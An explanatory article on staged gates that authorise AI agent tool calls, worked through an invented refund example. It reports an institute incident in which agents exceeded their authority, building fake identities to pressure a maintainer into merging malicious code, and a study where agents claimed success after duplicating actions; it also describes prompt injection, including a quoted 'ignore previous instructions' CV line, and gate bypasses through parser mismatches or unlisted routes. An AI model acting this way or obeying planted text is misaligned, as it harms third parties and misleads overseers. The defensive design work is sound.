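# Deterministic pipelines for gating AI agent actions: intake, origin verification, risk scoring and authorisation

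## What a staged gate is, with four requests followed through it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly requesting calls to software tools and reading the results until it has finished. Some tools only look up information, but others pay out money, delete records or run commands on a server, where a mistake can be hard to undo. A gate is software outside the model that determines whether each tool call runs.

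A staged gate reaches its decision in stages, each with a defined input, output and way of failing. A common arrangement has four stages. Intake rewrites the request in a single standard form. Origin verification checks which party sent the request and which instructions or data led to it. Risk scoring computes a number from the request and its context. Finally, authorisation allows the request, denies it, or escalates it, which means holding it until a person or another outside authority decides. In a deterministic gate, the same request under the same conditions always gets the same decision. Many of the designs that appeared in 2026 come from companies that sell such gates, but the principles behind them date from computer security research of the 1970s.

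### From text to tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes this process in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The application runs the function. It then sends the output to the model, and the model returns text or more tool calls. The guide's examples of what a tool might do include issuing a refund for a lost order.

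A refund call might contain the function name, an order number, an amount of 180 and a destination for the money. When the call arrives, it is only data in the application's memory, and no money moves until the application's code acts on it. A gate runs after the call arrives and before the code acts.

Checking the call against the schema is useful, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, so the amount will be a number and the destination will be present. But a refund to a thief's account fits the schema as well as a refund to the customer's card. The guide also advises developers not to ask the model to fill in arguments that the application already has, such as the order number in its example of a refund function. This advice bears more directly on security, because misleading text in the model's input cannot change an argument that the code supplies.

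### Why a valid credential is not enough

The payment service that sends the money requires a credential, such as a secret key or an access token, which the application holds. A valid credential shows that the request came from a system the service recognises, but not whether this refund is part of the task the customer set.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a separation of roles. A person asks for the task, a model picks the action, a runtime holds the credential and an outside service receives the request. These may be four different parties, and the credential identifies only one. The review therefore distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which settles whether that party may take this action for this task. It places the authorisation decision at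 the tool call instead of at login, and describes the security model for such decisions as underdeveloped.

An agent with permission to read a mailbox can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, as Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their survey of agent security. The permission is the same in both cases, but the text the agent has read beforehand is different.

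Shi and colleagues argue that no general method can prove in advance that a given agent will never misuse its permissions. They consider an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and carry out a forbidden deletion if, and only if, that program eventually stops. A perfect checker of agents would have to determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. A gate avoids this difficulty because it evaluates one call at a time and can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it. However, a harmless-looking command may prepare the way for a destructive one, and a gate that examines each call alone will miss harm that builds up from steps it would allow individually.

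### Capability beyond authority: the UK tests of July 2026

Agents can exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

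No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separated it from the institute's other systems. The institute had opened internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the result an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Bhushan designs authorisation systems for companies and so has a professional interest in this distinction, but the distinction fits the institute's account.

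The case is less clear-cut than the label suggests. According to the same account, nobody had told the agents that approaching real people was off limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the intended scope, but some agents with correct instructions also behaved this way. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

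A gate in front of the internet connection would have helped only with a policy narrower than "may use the internet". Such a policy might have allowed downloads from listed sites and denied posts, uploads and messages. To write it, somebody would have had to state limits that had not been stated for the test. AISI now plans finer network controls like these, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

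### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider can also steer an agent on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that the developer wanted the model only to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only leaves text where the system will read it.

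Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the visitor's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from instructions and data alike. David C thinks it very possible that this weakness in language models will never be completely fixed. The article recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, outside the model, that constrain what the system can do. For example, when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, so that an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more power than the stranger.

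The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, after a problem named in 1988 in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had its own permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

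Every component worked as its programmers had intended. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user who wants output in a certain file must then give the compiler the authority to write to that file along with its name.

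A refund agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It serves a customer, it has the shop's authority to pay, and a sentence in an uploaded document can supply the account number. A check on whether the agent may issue refunds will pass every time, so the gate also has to establish who gave the instruction to pay that account.

### What a gate must satisfy

A gate controls only the actions that have to pass through it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described the general form of such a mechanism and called it a reference monitor. It checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program or its user may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

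Anderson compared a commercial operating system of the day with these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A gate for an agent can easily have the same faults. An agent that can edit the file holding the gate's rules can tamper with the gate, and one that has a command line and a copy of the payment key can bypass it to send money.

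In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Anderson had left the identification of users to measures outside the reference monitor. Origin verification brings identification into the gate and widens it, because an agent's request has two kinds of source, the account that sent it and the text that prompted it.

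The same paper recommends refusing access by default and granting it only when a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone through, which may go unnoticed. Gates apply this principle when they fail closed, denying a request whenever they cannot complete a check.

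Current access control systems usually split the work between two components. In the *Glossary* published by NIST, the US standards agency, a policy decision point evaluates the applicable policies to reach a decision, and a policy enforcement point enforces it when a request arrives. For refunds, the decision point might be a central service that holds the rules, and the enforcement point might be the code directly in front of the payment service. A company can then keep one set of rules for many tools. The split also adds a way to fail, since a correct denial has no effect if the enforcing code ignores it or the money can leave by another route.

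### Deterministic, and still possibly wrong

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, gives a precise definition of determinism for such a gate. Fatmi's company, Faramesh Labs, builds the product that the paper describes. The definition uses three inputs. *A* is the action in its standard form, *P* is the set of policies in force, and *S* is the recorded state of the system at that moment, including such things as spending totals, rate limits and human approvals. The gate computes a decision

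*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*), where *d* is permit, defer or deny,

and it is deterministic if any two evaluations with the same *A*, *P* and *S* return the same *d*. "Defer" is Fatmi's word for escalation.

Under this definition, a deterministic gate can answer two identical tool calls differently if the recorded state has changed between them. Suppose an agent asks twice for the same $180 refund on the same order. The gate may allow the first request and deny the second, because by then the recorded state shows that the shop has paid. A gate that consulted an outside fraud service during an evaluation might not be deterministic, since the service could answer differently a second later and leave no record of why. Fatmi therefore recommends loading outside signals into the recorded state before evaluating, so that an auditor can rerun an old decision and get the same result. Human approval likewise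 changes *S*, and the gate then evaluates the request again.

A gate can be repeatable without being correct. In the company's own benchmark, the standardised request produced the same digital fingerprint in all 10,000 trials, but a gate that allowed every refund would be just as consistent. If a rule contains a misplaced zero, a deterministic gate will apply the wrong limit every time.

Fatmi acknowledges several of these limits. The paper does not address whether the agent's intention is correct, and Fatmi accepts that policies may be incomplete. The paper also assumes that every path to the tools passes through the gate and that the tools follow its decisions. Putting a vague request into a standard form does not resolve the ambiguity. If a customer with two orders writes "refund my order", the agent may choose the wrong order, and the gate will then evaluate a clear request for the wrong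 refund.

### Four refund requests

The four-stage scheme is a common pattern, but no single standard defines it. Fatmi's gate standardises an action and evaluates it without a separate scoring stage. Shi and colleagues propose dividing a measure of trust in the agent's information and intentions by a measure of the damage the action could do. The action runs if the ratio is high, goes to the user for confirmation if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. Published designs also differ in the order of their checks. Several bodies have standardised parts of the problem, and Bhushan lists some that companies must still combine themselves. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification covers the exchange between enforcement and decision points. The security organisation OWASP has published hooks for controlling agents as they run, and the WIMSE group at the Internet Engineering Task Force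 is working on credentials for software workloads.

In this invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A logged-in customer is chatting with the agent, which can call a tool that pays a given amount to a given destination. The shop's policy accepts a destination only from its own payment records or from a form that the logged-in customer fills in. A fixed formula turns facts such as the amount and the destination into a risk score. The gate allows requests that score below a lower threshold, denies those above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to a member of staff.

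| Stage | Receives | Adds | Returns for A: $180 to the card on file | Returns for B: $480 to the card on file | Returns for C: $180 to an account number that the agent copied from an attached document | Returns for D: $480 to a new account that the customer entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The agent's tool call | The canonical request | Canonical request | Canonical request | Canonical request | Canonical request |
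| Origin verification | The canonical request, the login session, the provenance labels | The sender and the source of each argument | Pass: destination from shop records | Pass: destination from shop records | Deny, with a reason code: destination from a document | Pass: destination from the customer |
| Risk scoring | The request and its verified origin | The risk score | 30 | 45 | Does not run | 70 |
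| Authorisation | The request, its origin and its score | The final decision | Allow | Escalate | Does not run | Deny |

Intake turns each of the four calls into a canonical request, a standard form shared by all requests for the same effect, so that a refund of "180" and one of "180.00 dollars" come out the same. Request A then passes through the remaining stages and the shop pays. Request B differs from A only in the amount, which raises the score past the lower threshold. If the staff member approves, the approval is added to the recorded state, and the gate evaluates B again and lets it run.

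Request C is for the same sum as A and comes from the same customer's session, with the same credential. The gate stops it because of a provenance label, a mark on a piece of data that records where it came from. The label on the account number points to the attached document, a source that the policy does not accept for destinations. The gate does not judge whether the document holds a planted instruction or is the customer's own bank statement. In either case it refuses the request at origin verification and returns a reason code, a fixed identifier for the check that failed. Because C never reaches risk scoring, its modest amount cannot count in its favour. An honest customer can enter the account number in the shop's form, which produces a new request with a different origin.

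Request D has that kind of origin, and it passes origin verification because the customer did enter the account number. This check establishes where the number came from but not whether the payment is safe, since a thief who had taken over the customer's login could fill in the same form. The larger amount and the unfamiliar destination together bring the score to 70, above the upper threshold, so the gate denies the refund.

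The customer behind D may be honest and will find the refusal a nuisance, but the gate has applied the shop's policy correctly. A false denial occurs when the gate refuses a request that the policy permits. This would happen to request A, an ordinary $180 refund, if the gate lost the record that the card came from the shop's own files. The gate could not complete the check, so it would fail closed and refuse the refund.

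## Intake: capturing every request and putting it in one standard form

Intake intercepts the agent's call, checks it against a schema, and replaces vague names and missing values with definite ones. It then writes the result in canonical form, computes a hash of that form, and attaches identifiers for tracking the request and its retries. A hash is a short string computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string. For request A in the refund example, the output would contain the order number, the amount of 180, the currency, the card on file, the hash and the identifiers.

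### Where the gate can intercept a call

A gate can sit inside the agent's program, on the network, or at the service that carries out the action. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compares four positions for Oathpost, a gate Shaw built. Two of them involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, or ordinary web traffic. The table adds the tool's own server as a fifth position.

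| Position of the gate | What reaches it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool function in the agent's program | Every argument and the tool's definition | The network address the tool contacts; code that calls a service without the wrapper |
| Hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call | The tool name and input, as the coding agent reports them | The separate actions of a script once it has started |
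| Gateway in front of an MCP server | The tool name and arguments of each MCP call | Calls by any other route |
| Proxy for the agent's web traffic | The destination and the top-level fields of the request | The tool's schema; local actions such as deleting a file |
| The tool's own server | Every call to that service, from any client | Calls to other services; the conversation behind the call |

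Shaw ran the same test cases through the first four positions. Wherever a position could carry a case, its decision and record matched the wrapper's, except for one defect. However, of 1,540 cases, the MCP gateway could not carry 1,195, the hook 1,188 and the web proxy 367. The test configuration accounts for 878 of the gateway's gaps and 857 of the hook's, which leaves over 300 for each. A company that writes one policy for all its agents may therefore find that a rule about web destinations has no effect at a wrapper, which has no destination to check.

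Designers respond by combining positions and blocking routes that bypass them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Network rules let the agent reach only the model, an agent gateway and the service that looks up network names, so it cannot connect to the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes. The gateway checks the arguments as well as the tool, because the same tool can scale a service to five copies or to none. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the permitted calls.

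The API server then applies its own admission policy, which blocks agents from deleting a workload or scaling it to zero. This check still applies if somebody steals a token and calls the API server directly. The gateway has more context about the task, but the admission policy is harder to bypass. The admission rules must match the tool servers' accounts as well as the agents', since the tool servers make the calls in normal use. Podala Narasimha's architecture calls for matching both, but the sample rule in the paper matches only the agents' accounts. The paper supports the design with four imagined attacks and reports no measurements.

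### Checking fields, resolving names and filling in defaults

The schema check can cover more than the presence and type of each field. For a refund, it might require a positive amount with at most two decimal places and a currency from a fixed list. It should also reject any field not in the schema, because the payment service may use a field that the gate ignores. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) make schema validation the first of six checks in their design, which they tried in a business system with 85 tools. A failed check returns a structured error so the agent can correct the call.

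A well-formed call may still be too vague to evaluate. An agent often starts from a phrase such as "downtown branch" when the software needs an identifier. Pan and Hou let the tool look up the identifier and, if two branches match, return both for the agent to choose from. They argue that ordinary code does this more reliably than a model, which may invent an identifier. In a gate, the lookup has to come before the decision, since a rule about branch 14 cannot be applied to a phrase. The tool must then use the identifier that the gate checked, because a second search may find a different branch.

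Missing values need the same treatment. Suppose a payment service refunds the whole order when a call omits the amount. A gate that reads the missing amount as zero would approve a $900 refund despite a $200 limit. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires software to fill in every default before evaluating the policy.

### One text for one request

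Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. These two texts describe the same refund:

```
{"order": "A-1042", "amount": 180.00, "currency": "USD"}
{"amount":1.8e2,"currency":"\u0055SD","order":"A-1042"}
```

The lower one lists the fields in a different order, writes 180 in scientific notation and gives the letter U as a numeric code. A hash function works on the bytes of the text, so the two have different hashes. A gate that compared hashes would treat them as unrelated requests.

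Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a single way to write any given JSON data. A program removes the whitespace between elements, writes numbers and strings as JavaScript does, and sorts the field names, including those inside nested objects. It leaves the order of lists alone, because that order may carry meaning, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both refunds then become the same text and have the same hash:

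```
{"amount":180,"currency":"USD","order":"A-1042"}
```

The document is informational, not an official internet standard. Its rules cover only notation. The number 180 and the text "180" remain different, as do an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent. The rules also do not supply defaults or recognise synonyms, so the schema check and the lookups have to settle such differences beforehand.

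Fatmi includes these steps in a broader standard form, the Canonical Action Representation. It records the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, context and "blast radius" (how much the action could affect). In one example, three versions of an email request receive the same hash. Two differ only in the order of their fields, a difference RFC 8785 would also remove. The third has an extra space at the end of the message and an empty metadata field, and RFC 8785 would preserve both. Another example reduces a sentence about deploying a payments service and two differently worded tool calls to the same action.

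To merge requests in this way, someone has to write rules for each tool. Removing a trailing space is harmless in an email but may change a password or a file name. If the rules merge two requests with different effects, permission for one also permits the other. An agent can also avoid a ban by rewording a call if the rules fail to merge the new wording with a banned request that has the same effect.

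### When the checker and the executor read the same bytes differently

A JSON request could contain the field "amount" twice, first with the value 18 and then with 1800. If the gate's parser kept the first value and the payment service's parser kept the last, the gate would approve a refund of $18 and the service would pay $1,800. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate names, so a gate that follows it rejects the request instead of choosing a value. The gate can also forward the canonical text it checked instead of the agent's original, which makes it less likely that the two parsers will produce different values.

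Large numbers cause similar trouble. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit format that cannot represent every integer above 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion). For example, 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, so a long account number could turn into a different one without any warning. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending longer integers as text.

The defect that Shaw found in Oathpost also begins at 2<sup>53</sup>, although the two programs did not disagree about a value. The hook for coding agents could not convert integers of that size or larger into text, treated the failure as an oversized input, and never checked the policy. If the operator had set the session to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision. By default, it did not stop the call and only increased a counter, so an agent could escape a limit of 100 search results by asking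 for 10<sup>30</sup>. Shaw's handwritten tests had missed the fault, which appeared in five of 1,360 generated cases.

A faulty translation can also leave the decision unchanged. Shaw deliberately made the interception code drop arguments, and in 97 of 217 such cases the gate still reached the right decision. Only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the loss. An auditor relying on those records would have had an inaccurate account of what the agent asked for.

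### One effect, five routes

An agent that operates a computer can often achieve the same effect by clicking on a screen, typing a command, calling an API, running a script or using an MCP server. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may grant access to one code repository. The on-screen dialog is protected by a check, but an unlisted command reaches the same stored permissions without going through that check. A company could write a separate rule for each route, but it would have to keep five rules consistent despite their different field names and defaults.

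Zhu and Wang's protocol has a normaliser for each route by which a request can arrive. Every normaliser translates requests into the same ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the quantity and the system that will make the change. The protocol applies its policy to these fields alone, so a request to share a document gets the same decision whether it began as a click or a command.

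To find the routes, an engineer starts from each lasting effect and works back to every entry point that can cause it. Software then checks this map by removing the gate from it. If any entry point still connects to the system it changes, the check fails because requests can bypass the gate. Adding a command or tool requires a new version of the inventory, which cancels permissions issued under the old one.

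The test version covers 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message and granting access, with five registered routes for each, or 60 in total. Permission obtained on one route is invalid on another, where the defaults may differ, so an agent that switches has to ask again. Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two simulated systems, and all 3,464 runs ended as specified. The protocol carried out 960 actions directly and 192 more after the agent had changed route and asked again. It denied the other 2,312, including 768 attempts to get a forbidden action through on another registered route and 192 requests through unregistered routes.

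Zhu and Wang also calculated how weaker designs would have classified the same scenarios. A guard on the screen alone would have got 33.3% right, and a shared policy over canonical requests 83.1%. The shared policy fails on 292 scenarios that need more than a common form: switches of route, changes to the data between permission and execution, and harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then sending it to an outsider.

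These percentages depend on the mix of scenarios, which the authors generated to test their own protocol. The requests were already divided into the required fields, so the normalisers did not have to interpret real clicks or commands. The code and run records are private.

The 192 denials of unregistered routes cover only requests that reached the gate, and an unlisted route may bypass it. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that the inventory matches the real system. They note that a source code scan can miss routes that a program creates while running, and recommend also collecting receipts from the systems that make the changes. A change without a matching permission would then point to a missing route.

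### Retries and idempotency keys

Suppose the gate allows request A and the shop pays the $180, but the reply gets lost, so the request times out and the agent tries again. The gate cannot determine from the hash whether this is a retry, because a customer may be entitled to two equal refunds on the same order. An idempotency key identifies one intended operation, so it stays the same across retries and changes only for a new refund. A separate request identifier distinguishes the individual attempts in the gate's log.

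*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft for an internet standard, describes how a web service should handle these keys. The service processes a request with a new key normally and answers a repeated one with the earlier result. It returns an error if the key arrives with different contents or while the original request is still running. The payment company Stripe works similarly, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which the same key would start a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises customers to retry within 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original request.

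An agent might instead check whether the first attempt worked before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in 25,930 runs with simulated services. The strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way.

Li proves that checking alone cannot ensure a task is completed exactly once unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request arrives, every check gives the same result as for a lost one. An agent that always completes the task after a loss must retry at some point, and if the original request is only delayed and arrives after the retry, both take effect.

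Letting agents attach a key to every action that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When software outside the model attached the keys, agents completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. This favours assigning keys at intake, especially as agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

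The gate still needs a key that lets it recognise a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. Two identical payments in one period would share a key even if both were intended, while a retry just after the period ends would get a new one. Fatmi uses the hash of the canonical action. In the company's benchmark, a million duplicate requests caused no double execution. However, an intended repetition needs an exception in the policy. Zhu and Wang combine identifiers for the task and the request, so the key stays the same if the route changes. This works only if the agent cannot give a retry a new identifier. For refunds, the shop could use the return case number, which its own software assigns.

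### Commands, generated code and free text

The schema for a command-line tool may have a single field that accepts any text. Every command then passes the schema check, whether it lists files or deletes them. RFC 8785 can make the surrounding JSON uniform, but two differently written commands with the same effect will still have different hashes. Searching for forbidden words is unreliable because a script can assemble a command from harmless-looking pieces. Shaw cites a study, ToolRosetta, in which four of five specialised guards raised more false alarms when an action appeared as a shell command instead of a function call. On one benchmark, their false alarm rates rose by 21 to 47 percentage points.

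One solution is to replace the command line with narrower tools, such as "restart this service", whose arguments a schema can describe. Zhu and Wang recommend this for shell and script access, which they otherwise exclude from the protection they claim for their protocol. The agent loses some flexibility, and somebody has to build a tool for each permitted operation.

When a task requires generated code, designers can restrict what the code can reach. Podala Narasimha runs it in a temporary sandbox with no credentials and normally no internet access. The script can process data inside the sandbox, but the agent has to make an ordinary tool call through the gateway to change anything outside it. The protection depends on the sandbox, which may have flaws.

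Alternatively, the agent can propose a change for a person to review. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can open a pull request (a proposed edit that takes effect only after someone accepts it) or produce a dry run, which shows the expected result without making the change. Pan and Hou include a similar preview step before execution. A reviewer can judge the listed changes without working out what a script does, although a careless reviewer may still accept a harmful change.

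Ordinary writing has no equivalent of a dry run. Intake can establish the recipient, attachments and exact wording of an email to a customer, but the schema check will accept a promise the shop cannot keep, because it is valid text.

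## Origin verification: who sent the request, and whose instruction it carries

Intake produces a canonical request, which specifies the agent's proposed action. Origin verification then establishes which software sent the request, whose authority it uses, and what text or data led the agent to make it. A request can pass two of these checks and fail the third. Request C in the refund example comes from the shop's own agent, in a logged-in customer's session, but its account number comes from an attached document.

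Surapani and colleagues use two graphs to describe the problem. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while a provenance graph records where content came from and where it may go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may carry an attacker's instructions.

### Which software sent the request

Many services accept a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who has it. If an attacker copies the token from a log file, the service cannot distinguish the attacker from the agent. Signed requests remove this weakness. The sender signs each request with a private key that it never transmits, and the gate checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

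Suppose the program that runs the refund agent signs request A. The signature covers the hash of the canonical request, the gate's address, the current time, a key identifier and a nonce, which is a random value for one-time use. The gate checks it in six steps:

1. It looks up the key in its own register and refuses the request if the key is unknown, expired or revoked.
2. It recomputes the hash from the request it received. If somebody has changed the amount or the destination, the hashes differ.
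3. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the signature covers every required field.
4. It compares the signed address with its own, so that nobody can take a request meant for a test system and send it to the live one.
5. It checks freshness by requiring a signed time within, say, the last 60 seconds.
6. It searches a list of recent nonces. If the nonce is already there, somebody is replaying an old request. Otherwise, the gate adds it to the list.

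The gate can delete a nonce once the request is too old to pass the time check. If several copies of the gate are running, they need a shared list of used nonces, or an attacker could replay the request to each copy. A legitimate retry has a new timestamp and nonce but the same idempotency key, so it passes the replay check and the gate still recognises it as a repeat.

A service can protect tokens with proof of possession. It ties each token to a public key and requires a fresh signature from the matching private key whenever somebody uses the token, so a copied token is useless without that private key.

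The private key also needs protection, since any program that can read it can pose as the agent. Workload identity systems, such as those based on the open standard SPIFFE, reduce this risk with short-lived credentials. The platform checks facts about a running program, such as its machine and system account, then issues a credential that names the program.

These methods identify only the software, so a refund agent that has just read a planted instruction still passes.

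### On whose behalf the agent acts

An agent's authority usually comes from more than one party. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. A user may ask for something that the operator forbids, and an operator may offer a tool that a particular user isn't allowed to use. In a sound delegation chain, each party can pass on some or all of its authority but cannot add to it.

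Michalak (2026) proposed signed records for such chains in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*. A signed envelope fixes the agent's permitted actions at the start of a session, and each handover to another agent produces a receipt. No later envelope may permit actions that an earlier one did not. The enforcement point also issues a receipt for each decision. The name comes from internet routing, where the holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce them. The draft was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force and has expired.

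The following invented chain of three hops leads to request A:

| Hop | Maximum refund | Order | Destination | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to support agent | $500 | Any order by this customer | Card on file, or an account entered in the shop's form | 15:00 |
| Support agent to refund agent | $200 | A-1042 | Card on file | 14:30 |
| Refund agent to payment worker | $180 | A-1042 | Card on file | 14:10 |

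Each record names the recipient's public key, includes the hash of the previous record, and carries the signature of the party granting the authority. The payment worker sends request A at 14:05. The gate already trusts the shop's key and uses it to verify the shop's signature on the grant to the support agent. It then verifies the support agent's signature on the grant to the refund agent, the refund agent's signature on the grant to the payment worker, and the payment worker's signature on the request.

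The gate also requires each record to permit only actions that the previous record permits, so *S*<sub>3</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *S*<sub>1</sub>, where *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub> and *S*<sub>3</sub> are the sets of actions that the three records permit. Here the amounts fall from $500 to $200 to $180, and the limits in the other columns don't loosen. If a planted instruction had led the refund agent to grant the worker $400, the signature would still be valid, but the gate would reject the chain because $400 exceeds $200. Signed payment mandates apply similar limits to purchases.

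Narrowing at each hop does not limit the total. The refund agent could grant $200 to each of three workers, and each chain would pass even though together they allow $600. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such totals one of the main unsolved problems. For this shop, the gate could keep a running total against the original $500, but only if all the workers use the same gate.

### The web's version of the problem

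Websites have long received requests that carry valid credentials but come from the wrong origin. In cross-site request forgery, a user logs in to a bank's site, which stores a cookie in the browser. The user then opens an attacker's page, which submits a hidden transfer form to the bank. If the browser attaches the cookie, the bank receives a correctly authenticated request that the user never meant to make.

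A bank can defend itself by putting a random token in each of its forms and refusing submissions without one, since the attacker's page cannot read the token. Browsers can also report which site a request came from and withhold cookies from requests that other sites start.

In request C, the document takes the place of the attacker's page, and the application adds its payment credential to any call the agent makes. The web's remedies depend on the browser keeping pages apart, but a language model does not separate the user's request from outside text. A secret token would not help if the agent could use it, because the agent would attach it to the forged call too. Software outside the model therefore has to track where the text came from.

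### How a provenance label reaches an argument

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, labels data and sets rules for combining the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies it to AI agents. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When software derives a value from several others, the result receives the join of their labels, written ⊔. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that all the sources have in common. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

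A policy sets the most restrictive label that it accepts for each part of a call. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to call a tool and ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> the label on argument *i*, with π and π<sub>*i*</sub> as the policy's limits. In the notation of Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from largely the same group, a call complies if

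ℓ ⊑ π and ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> ⊑ π<sub>*i*</sub> for every argument *i*,

where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Trusted data can go where the policy accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data cannot go where the policy demands trusted data.

For request C, the customer's message supplies the order number and the shop's records supply the amount, so both have the label T. The attached document has the label U. A separate step extracts the account number from the document, and the number inherits U. The resulting call is

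refund<sup>T</sup>(order<sup>T</sup>, amount<sup>T</sup>, destination<sup>U</sup>).

The policy requires the destination to have the label T, so the gate denies the call and returns a reason code. In request A, the destination comes from the shop's records and has the label T.

This works because the extraction is a separate step. If the model reads the document and writes the whole call, the gate cannot determine which words influenced which argument. The cautious rule is to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. The order number and the amount then become untrusted too, as does every later call in the conversation. Under this rule, even request A would fail if the customer had attached a harmless letter of complaint.

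Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. Even with no attack under way, cautious labelling cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks.

### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents this spread by having the model plan before it sees any untrusted text. It uses two models, a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables. Because the privileged model never sees those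 results, a planted instruction cannot add a step to the plan.

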